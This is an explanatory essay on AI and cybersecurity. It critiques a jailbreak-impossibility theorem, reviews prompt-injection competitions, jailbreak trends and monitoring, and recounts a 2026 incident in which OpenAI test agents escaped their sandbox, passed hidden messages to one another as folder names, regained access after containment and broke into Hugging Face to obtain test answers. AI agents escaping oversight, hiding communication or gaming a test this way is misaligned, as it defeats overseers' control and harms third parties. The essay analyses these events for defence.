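1. A policy deems some prompts unacceptable and blocks them. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For some unacceptable prompts, then, every program that prints them is longer than n bits.
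3. Suppose a checker could confirm this for a particular prompt by verifying a proof.
4. Write a search program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
5. Only one part of the search program depends on n, namely the number n itself. Writing down 1 billion takes about 30 bits, so for large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
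6. The search program would then print a prompt that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. In the proof, the checker cannot confirm a statement about the length of a program, whereas a guardrail has to detect that a prompt asks for something forbidden. It can refuse a request for stolen passwords without finding the shortest program that would print the request. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones the policy already blocks.

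The theorem doesn't imply that every system has a jailbreak, because it also holds for a chatbot that refuses everything. Nobody can jailbreak that chatbot, yet all six steps apply to it, since it blocks infinitely many prompts and no checker can confirm the program lengths for all of them. The same is true of a bank's chatbot that gives prewritten answers to 200 approved questions and rejects any other text.

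Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second proof for this situation, with two cases. In the first, some blocked prompt needs a program longer than n bits to print it, and the earlier argument applies. In the second, every blocked prompt has a program of n bits or fewer that prints it. This must happen once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, because a program can always contain the prompt and print it. The statement that a prompt needs a longer program is then false for every blocked prompt, and the checker correctly does not confirm it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but it contains no true statement that the checker fails to confirm, which is what the theorem is supposed to produce.

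These objections concern the preprint. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In the published abstract, Vassilev no longer mentions Gödel or promises practical approaches, but still claims to establish limits on the robustness of AI security. NIST still explains the result through Gödel in its announcement, which came after publication.

Every useful general-purpose chatbot may well have a jailbreak, but the evidence for this comes from testing. The same evidence supports Vassilev's practical advice, which is sensible even without the theorem. He wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

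### What a finite rulebook can't certify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a sounder theorem for AI systems that write programs. In its hypothetical setup, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which reads the code and decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook counts as checkable if there is finite, machine-verifiable evidence for each program it covers.

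Suppose programs must never delete the company's backups. If a program breaks this rule, the number of steps it runs before the deletion is simple evidence, which anyone can check by running the program that far. But no rulebook can supply evidence for every program that obeys the rule. If one did, we could use it to solve the halting problem, as in the earlier example of the secret key.

A safe program that the rulebook misses can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved that none exists. The program is probably safe, but nobody can certify it today, however closely they read it.

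For any gatekeeper that never approves a dangerous program, there is also a recipe for writing a safe program that it fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and deletes the backups if it finds any. Because the gatekeeper never approves a dangerous program, no such evidence exists, so the search continues forever and the program does no harm. This program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

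In all these cases the gatekeeper errs by holding back something safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the same notion of shortest programs as Vassilev to show that a verifier that never certifies a violation also errs this way. It will fail to certify some cases that comply with the policy, once they are complex enough. Neither theorem shows that a gatekeeper must approve a dangerous case.

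A strict checker can be both safe and useful if people accept that it will reject some harmless programs. The Linux kernel's verifier, for example, admits small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, only if it can prove them safe. Programmers have to rewrite the rest, much as they do when the Rust compiler rejects harmless code.

If programs may run for only a million steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it in a sandbox for that long and watching what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict.

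Such cases are rare among programs not designed to cause trouble. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test covering only the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none. These results are only modestly reassuring, because attackers write programs deliberately and random instructions are a poor model of what an AI agent produces.

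The theorem has little bearing on a chatbot's reply, which is a finite text that anyone can read in full. Deciding whether the reply is harmful requires human judgement rather than computation.

### Missed attacks and refused users

Chatbot developers still have to choose between blocking more legitimate requests and missing more harmful ones. Many use a classifier, a separate model that scores each exchange for signs of misuse, and block whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with a serious crime.

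| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100 | 0 | 999,900 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | about 100 |

At the strict setting, about 99% of the people refused have done nothing wrong, even though the classifier misjudges only 1% of harmless requests. That may be acceptable for questions about biological weapons but absurd for questions about homework, so it makes sense to set the threshold by topic. Moving the threshold reduces either missed attacks or wrongful refusals at the expense of the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. A report that a new safeguard blocks more attacks therefore means little unless it includes the number of harmless requests refused.

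Instead of approving or rejecting a case, a gatekeeper that demands proof can keep working on it without deciding, which does not help a customer waiting for an answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more generally, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no method for verifying highly capable AI systems can be at once infallible, complete and fast enough to use.

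### A competition to fool AI agents

The best public evidence about prompt injection comes from competitions with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one, held on the online platform Gray Swan Arena, in which participants tried to make agents break their policies. Vassilev cites it as evidence that such attacks succeed almost every time.

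Dziemian and colleagues used the same platform for their three-week competition, which had $40,000 in prizes. They wrote 41 scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. In each, an agent doing a harmless task read material that the participant partly controlled, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

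An attack generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and then conceal it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the concealment. Concealment matters because users mostly see only the reply.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Gemini succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, while attacks on Claude Opus succeeded in 13. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

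A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be above 99%. This is one reason a near-perfect success rate in one study need not conflict with a tiny one in another. Real attempts vary in quality and some scenarios are harder than others, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

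Claude Opus may also be vulnerable in the scenarios where nobody beat it. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 320 per scenario. Even if all 320 attempts at a scenario failed, the true chance of success could still be nearly 1% per attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. The competition counted texts and removed only exact duplicates, so participants could reuse a good template with small changes and have each version counted as a new success. The steady growth therefore shows that a discovery remained useful throughout the competition, but not how many different weaknesses the models had. This makes it hard to say whether defenders face a worse problem here than in the fuzzing experiments, where each further vulnerability took exponentially more effort to find.

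The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A criminal who sends a hidden instruction to a stranger's assistant would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn of the conversation. Most of the models also ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, although that mode seemed to help the one model tested with and without it.

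### Have attacks become harder?

Universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards in general rather than for one request, have become harder to find. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around every system they tested.

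This is useful even without a guarantee. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes nearly seven hours, a curious teenager will probably give up, and the developer has much longer to notice the attempts and close the account. The delay makes less difference to an organised group, which can find the jailbreak once and then share it. The benefit therefore depends on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and blocks it.

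Automation can also make hours of human work an unreliable measure of how hard a weakness is to find, as better fuzzers did for software. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

More recent models have held up better in at least one test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers combined known techniques, either at random or with expert guidance, and found no universal jailbreak for the latest Claude and GPT models or the versions before them. In the two models that were susceptible, they found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks with expert guidance as with random search.

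That factor of ten is a reason to be cautious about the zeros. If the result depends so heavily on who is searching, a more skilled team or a new technique might find jailbreaks where this team found none. Böhme described the same limit for fuzzing, where an estimate holds only for attackers no better equipped than the tester.

Progress can also be uneven within one company. Testers using expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for biology in version 4.3 of xAI's Grok but none in version 4.5. In every other area, they found at least as many in the later version.

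### Retraining, filters and missing knowledge

After learning of an attack, a developer can train the next version of the model to resist it. Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because the collection includes attacks chosen for having beaten it. At most 369 attacks, nine per scenario, were chosen this way. Even if all of them worked and are excluded, attacks still succeeded against the older model about 36% of the time. The improvement is therefore real for these attacks. But nobody had adapted them to the new model, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods broke defences for which no successful attacks had been reported.

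Developers can update classifiers more quickly than the model itself, because they don't have to retrain the model. Classifiers still use computing time, so some designs run a check that needs little computation on everything and a more intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes two-stage classifiers of this sort developed at Anthropic. Recruited attackers tested the system with support from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. The AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested it.

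Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Like a memory-safe language, this doesn't depend on foreseeing the attack, because no prompt can extract what the model never learned and can't work out. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that it might not last if someone trained the model further. Filtering also can't prevent prompt injection, because that attack exploits the ability to follow instructions, which an assistant needs to be useful.

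Further training can also undo other safeguards. According to Help Net Security, a Stanford laboratory used attacks of this kind to get past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%.

### Reporting a weakness in a model

Developers rely on outsiders to find many of these attacks. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and Gray Swan regularly repeats its competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bounty now covers agents as companies sell them. New rounds matter because developers can train models against old attacks, and a good score on those attacks then proves little.

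Developers can still use old attacks to check that a weakness has not returned. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, government testers and academic papers. Each follows a fixed template that a computer can apply to any request, so a developer could run the whole set against every new version. Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password told Help Net Security that such tests should start automatically whenever a company updates a model, changes its instructions or reconfigures an agent.

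Researchers who find a serious attack have begun to follow the customs of software disclosure. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which describes the AI Security Institute's automated technique, says that the institute told the two affected companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it and were working on mitigations. To limit misuse, the paper omits the code, the attack texts and important details of the method.

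When a fix exists, it can reach people faster than a software patch. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all its customers at once, whereas the hospital in the earlier example had to install its patch itself. But the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

Sharing reports between companies is the weakest part of the system. In the competition, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on Claude. Other developers therefore need to know about attacks that beat the best-defended model. Yet the organisers gave each developer only the attacks on its own model and on open-weight ones. They gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes, so a company might not hear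 of a successful attack on a rival's model unless one of the institutes passed it on.

A common format for reports would help with this, even if the attacks stayed private. It would have to record more than a CVE does, because a jailbreak works only some of the time. A useful entry would list the model version, how often the attack worked, how often it worked with different wording, and which other models it affected. A developer could then repeat the trials after an update and publish how far the success rate had fallen.

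## What can monitoring detect when the vulnerability is unknown?

Monitoring can reveal an attack through an unknown flaw because most of what intruders do once inside is familiar, such as running commands, reading files, logging in to other machines and copying data out. These actions are hard to spot because busy systems produce millions of harmless events that look much the same. In the cases covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 48% of organisations first learned of the intrusion from someone outside, sometimes the intruder.

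### Familiar effects of an unfamiliar flaw

In the invented example of the document server, nobody at the law firm knew that the program mishandled oversized images, but the staff noticed large transfers at night. The transfers would have looked the same if the criminals had guessed a password. The table lists some traces such an intruder might leave.

| What the intruder does | Where the trace appears | Why it stands out |
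|---|---|---|
| Makes the image function run a command | List of running programs | A function that opens images has no reason to start a command line |
| Reads the server's stored passwords | File access records | The server normally reads that file only when it starts |
| Logs in to a second machine | Login records | That account has never used that machine |
| Copies client files out | Network traffic | Far more data leaves than on an ordinary night |

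Only the first row relates to the image flaw, and even there staff would see the flaw's result rather than the flaw itself. Monitoring works less well when a flaw lets the attacker finish in one step. If key-management software leaks a secret key in reply to an ordinary request, staff may have nothing more to notice until somebody uses the key.

Much security software searches for signatures, patterns taken from known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. A signature cannot match an exploit that nobody has seen. It can still match the tools an intruder installs afterwards, and intruders often reuse tools. BEACON, part of a ready-made attack kit called Cobalt Strike, was the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, but it fell to fourth place in 2025.

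Anomaly detection flags departures from normal activity on a system, so it doesn't need an earlier example of the attack. It also flags harmless departures, such as an accountant working until midnight at the end of the tax year. If an intruder was already present when the software learned what was normal, the software may treat the intruder's activity as normal too.

Defenders can also set traps, such as a fake administrator account or a file named "passwords" that no employee has any reason to open. Anyone who uses one has either made a mistake or means harm. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) warns that zero-day attacks are so rare that honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers, are unlikely to observe one. A decoy inside a hospital's own network has a better chance because it only has to detect intruders who have already targeted that hospital, but it still fails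 if they never come across it.

### Nine alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, and 10 of them belong to an attack. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company gets 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones every day. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 830 hours, which is a day's work for more than 100 people.

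| Detector | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Flags every malicious event | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Raises a hundredth as many false alarms | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Alerts only if a second, independent detector agrees | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

Malicious events are so rare that reducing false alarms helps the analysts far more than flagging more of the malicious events. The last row optimistically assumes that the second detector is as accurate as the first and that the two make unrelated mistakes. A new backup program that moves a lot of data at three in the morning, for example, could set off both a detector for large transfers and one for activity at odd hours. Decoys, such as an account that nobody uses, largely avoid false alarms because hardly any of the 10 million events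 will involve them.

A company can't ignore the less serious alerts either. Mandiant reports that criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which does the more serious damage. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. This advice is sound when the detector is usually right, but no team can treat 10,000 alerts a day as high priority.

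### Ten chances to notice

Anderson's attacker needs only one missed flaw to get in, but the defender can then detect the attack by noticing any one of the steps that follow. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each. The attacker gets through all ten unnoticed with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the defender detects about 89% of such attacks.

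Some of those detections come too late to prevent much harm. The chance of noticing at least one of the first three steps is only 49%, and if the attacker takes the data on the tenth step, an alert at that point is mainly useful for finding out what was lost.

The larger problem is that the chances of detection at different steps usually aren't independent. Suppose half of all intrusions stay on equipment that nobody monitors, where the chance of detection at each step is zero, and the other half cross well-monitored machines, where it is 40%. The average is still 20%, but the defender catches none of the first half and nearly all of the second, or about 50% of intrusions overall.

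The intruders who stay in a network longest seem to seek out systems that often lack the security software companies install on ordinary computers. According to Mandiant, they target hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, and devices at the edge of an organisation's network. These intruders also prefer genuine credentials and built-in administrative tools to malware, so each step looks ordinary.

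Some intruders also delete the logs, which removes the evidence of several steps at once. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a separate machine immediately and raising an alarm if they stop arriving. An intruder who controls the server then can't erase entries that have already been sent.

If the staff wait for alerts on two different steps before investigating, they get fewer false alarms, but the chance of catching the ten-step attack falls from 89% to about 62%, even with independent sensors.

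### How long attacks go unnoticed

The best-known measurement of zero-day attacks comes from Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec and had records of when files were downloaded on 11 million real computers. According to *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), a later summary of the study, they started with vulnerabilities that were already public and antivirus signatures for malware that exploited them. They collected the fingerprints of all the files those signatures matched, then looked up when each fingerprint first appeared in the download records. A file that appeared before the vulnerability became public pointed to a zero-day attack.

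In the study behind the 312-day average that Lbath and colleagues cite, researchers found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. Individual attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. These periods end at public disclosure, so they do not show how long any one victim took to notice an intruder. The sample is small, and the method misses attacks that leave no file or whose files never received a signature.

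The study is still good evidence that old records are worth keeping. The download histories didn't reveal the attacks at the time, but they did years later, once someone knew what to search for. They also contained fingerprints and dates rather than the contents of people's files.

Mandiant puts the median dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and detection, at 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, the records of how it began are gone.

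These figures cover all types of intrusion. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of them, and many of those exploits probably used flaws that were already public. The 122-day median also covers North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities, which requires no software flaw.

Google Cloud's summary of the report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), suggests that the median rose because attackers have become better at evading defences. A change in the mix of cases could also explain the rise. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. This shift would raise the median even if no group had become better at evading defences.

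| Who first noticed or told the victim | All intrusions, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Organisations made 43% of detections themselves in 2024, so internal detection seems to be improving. Short dwell times in the ransomware column don't necessarily reflect good detection, because an extortionist has to announce the attack to get paid, which ends the dwell time even if the defender has noticed nothing.

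All of these statistics leave out intrusions that nobody has found. If 40 of every 100 intrusions stay hidden, and those 40 have the longest dwell times, the true median is at about the 83rd percentile of the 60 that defenders found. It could be several times the published figure. Better monitoring can raise the published figure, because a company that installs new sensors may discover an intruder who has been there for three years. Mandiant's data also cover only the cases it investigates, and an organisation that never notices an intruder has no reason to call an investigator.

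### A forged login and a mailbox log

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into the Microsoft mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people (IT Brew, 2024). The group had stolen a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show who a user is. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with it also opened business and government mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on the service, as quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

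A forged token passed the same checks as a real one, so a search for failed passwords would have found nothing. The intruders also didn't need to install anything on their victims' computers. But they did have to read the mail, because that was the purpose of the operation.

The US State Department noticed suspicious email activity on 15 June. The next day, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, a rule that the department called "Big Yellow Taxi" raised alarms. The rule analysed the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to individual mail items. The department could write such a rule by knowing what normal access to its mail looked like, without knowing about the stolen key or the flaw.

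Microsoft took longer to work out the cause. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024) reports that Microsoft first attributed the attack to traditional hacking methods and only later discovered the forged tokens. Almost a year after the intrusion, Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key.

Without the mailbox log, the department would not have had the record that tied its suspicion to particular messages, and the group might have kept reading email for much longer. The group had been active since May, and the State Department was the first victim to detect it. ISACA notes that not every customer had access to the log, so some other victims may have had no comparable way to notice the intrusion.

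### What the operator of an AI system can record

Any company that runs a model for customers can monitor the model's servers like any other servers. It can also record the model's inputs, outputs and tool use.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other material the model reads | A hidden instruction in an email | An instruction worded in a way the filter doesn't recognise |
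| Outputs | Content that the policy forbids | A harmful action that the reply leaves out |
| Tool calls | An assistant forwarding a whole inbox | A permitted tool put to an unintended use |
| Network traffic | Data going to an unfamiliar address | Data travelling through an approved service |
| Written reasoning, if the model produces it | A plan to get around a restriction | A plan the model does not write down |

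Tool calls are probably the most useful record for detecting prompt injection. An operator may not recognise a stranger's message as an attack, but can see that the assistant has sent 4,000 emails to an address the user has never written to. The model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts, but only the company running the model can read it. Outside victims of an AI agent have to work from their own logs.

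Privacy limits how much of this an operator should keep. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products, so a complete store of prompts is worth stealing. Records of what an agent did may contain passwords and access tokens. A hospital that deletes prompts after 30 days reduces this danger, but if somebody describes a new attack three months later, it can't search the deleted prompts for signs of that attack.

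Bilge and Dumitras solved this problem with file fingerprints, which are the same for every copy of a file. Fingerprints would work poorly for prompts, since changing one word changes the fingerprint and attackers vary their wording. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text early but keep records of which tools the model used, when, and on whose behalf for a longer period.

Cost also limits monitoring. A second model that reads everything an agent reads and writes, at a fifth of the price per word, adds about 20% to the computing bill, so operators must choose where to use such monitors. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It adopted the rule after its own test agents broke into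 another company.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that left their sandbox in July 2026 were running as agents in a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

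The incident reports leave little doubt that the agents exploited unknown flaws. OpenAI's technical report says the agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), from Artifactory's maker, JFrog, also refers to zero-days. OpenAI applies the same label to two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, counts at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies. The agents also used ordinary weaknesses, such as credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public.

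| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of both |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the network; the test continued |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert led responders to the takeover, and they rebuilt the service |
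| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI noticed nothing further until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Unusual requests involving Artifactory's credentials set off an alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its alert with the intrusion at Hugging Face |

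According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort real warnings from daily noise, and correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This is the approach in the last row of the false-alarm table. But the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekends had been a weak point.

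The agents were also noisy. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. If each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, Hugging Face could have expected about 18 alarms. A patient human spy would take far fewer actions, so detecting these agents is little evidence of how well the same monitoring would work against a spy.

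Some of the agents' activity blended in with normal use. They controlled the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face by putting commands in a public dataset on the site, and the machines fetched new commands every five seconds. A detector for unfamiliar addresses would have missed this traffic because it went to Hugging Face's own service, although a detector for regular timing might have caught the five-second interval. At OpenAI, the agents wrote messages to one another as folder names in Artifactory, which an ordinary log would have recorded as folder creation.

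Hugging Face was partly lucky to be able to reconstruct so much of the attack afterwards. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that many of the details came from the agents' own logs. The company recovered these from an outside server the agents were using as a base and matched them with its own platform's logs. An attacker who cleaned up that server would have left much less evidence.

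A fake credential might have given an earlier warning. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset and checked what they allowed before sharing them. If Hugging Face had planted a fake among them, that check could have raised an alarm the day before the break-in. OpenAI is now adding tripwires of this kind to its own research systems.

OpenAI's monitoring had produced useful alerts before the intrusion. On 27 June, two weeks earlier, responders traced the network scan to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. When the next alert came on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

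The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because some agents openly wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI made the estimate after using the incident to improve its monitors, and it doesn't say how often they raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, a million harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

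No outsider has confirmed the estimate either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation, so the detection dates are based on the companies' accounts. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

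## What can incident response and patching achieve after discovery?

Incident response can end an intrusion before anyone knows which flaw the intruder used, and a patch can then remove the flaw from every machine that installs it. The usual problem is delay. Vendors take a median of about nine days to patch a zero-day that attackers are already using, and many operators take weeks or months to install the patch. In 2026, one attacker broke into a victim's systems less than four hours after starting work on the exploit.

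### From alert to repair

Suppose the law firm in the invented example has just traced its large night-time transfers to the document server. The firm can begin most of these steps before anyone knows about the image flaw.

| Step | What the law firm does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Checks that the transfers are not a backup job | Records of normal traffic |
| Contain | Disconnects the server and disables the accounts it used | An inventory of systems; authority to shut them down |
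| Preserve evidence | Copies the server's memory, disk and logs | Storage the intruder can't reach |
| Mitigate | Blocks image uploads once the vendor suspects the image function | A list of features it can do without |
| Patch | Installs the vendor's fix | A spare machine for testing it |
| Recover | Rebuilds the server and restores the documents | Tested backups |
| Notify | Tells the vendor, its clients and the authorities | A list of contacts and legal deadlines |
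| Learn | Works out why the transfers went unnoticed for weeks | Time and money to change things |

The steps overlap. The firm should call the vendor on the first day, because the vendor can't start on a patch until it knows about the attack. Containment can also destroy evidence. Switching off the server stops the intruder but erases the server's memory, while unplugging the network cable stops the transfers and preserves it.

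*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the US government's standard guidance on incident response. It divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST (2025) considers all six vital to incident response. Organisations do most of the first three before anything goes wrong, so a firm that starts planning only when an intrusion happens has missed much of this work.

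The authority to act is the easiest item to overlook. If only the managing partner can approve a shutdown and she is on a long flight, the intruder may keep access for another night. A written rule allowing any responder to halt a test after a suspicious alert might also have changed OpenAI's June 2026 decision to let its agents' test continue.

Some problems with backups appear only when a firm tries to restore from them. The intruder in the example entered on 1 July, and the firm noticed on 20 August. If the firm keeps backups for 30 days, every copy dates from after the break-in and may contain the intruder's tools. The firm would have to reinstall the server program from a clean source and restore only the documents. Practising this beforehand would show the firm how long it takes.

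A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The intruder in the example may have stolen passwords that still work after the vendor has fixed the image function. Rebuilding a system may not keep an intruder out either. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after the company rebuilt Artifactory.

### Before a patch exists

The vendor may need weeks to produce a patch, and customers have to manage without one until then, which can mean taking systems offline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, the PHP flaws of October 2026 let anyone run commands on a web server without a password. The US National Security Agency told organisations that could not fix their websites immediately to take them offline. Germany, France and four other European countries temporarily took down some government sites.

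PHP's maintainers had received the reports in August and spent two months working on the fix with OpenAI and outside researchers. Four days before the flaws became public, Amazon spotted someone trying to exploit them. Within days of publication, attackers were breaking into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. An inventory matters partly because an organisation could follow the agency's advice only if it knew which of its sites ran PHP.

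*Talos* (2017) proposes a narrower mitigation than taking a whole site down. It disables the vulnerable function by making it return an error that the rest of the program already handles. In the document server, the image function would report that it can't open the file. Staff would lose image previews but keep everything else. Somebody has to know which function contains the flaw, but not how to repair it.

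### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The measured time between disclosure and attack depends heavily on which flaws a study includes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 298 days among 2,389 flaws with evidence of exploitation dated after their disclosure. A quarter of the gaps were shorter than 28 days, and another quarter were longer than three and a half years. Lbath and colleagues found a much shorter median, 2 to 5 days, because they left out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after their CVE record. Both medians are probably too long, because catalogues lag behind attacks.

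Operators have to plan for fast attacks because they can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes one such attack, which the security firm GreyNoise investigated. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security advisory in August 2026. Four days later, an attacker began building exploits with AI agents, and the first break-in came less than four hours after that. GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

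An organisation that patched within three days would have escaped this attacker, while one that patched monthly might not have. Later defences also worked in many places. The attacker gained control of the central system for managing users and computers at only 12 identified organisations, and a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, blocked at least one attempt.

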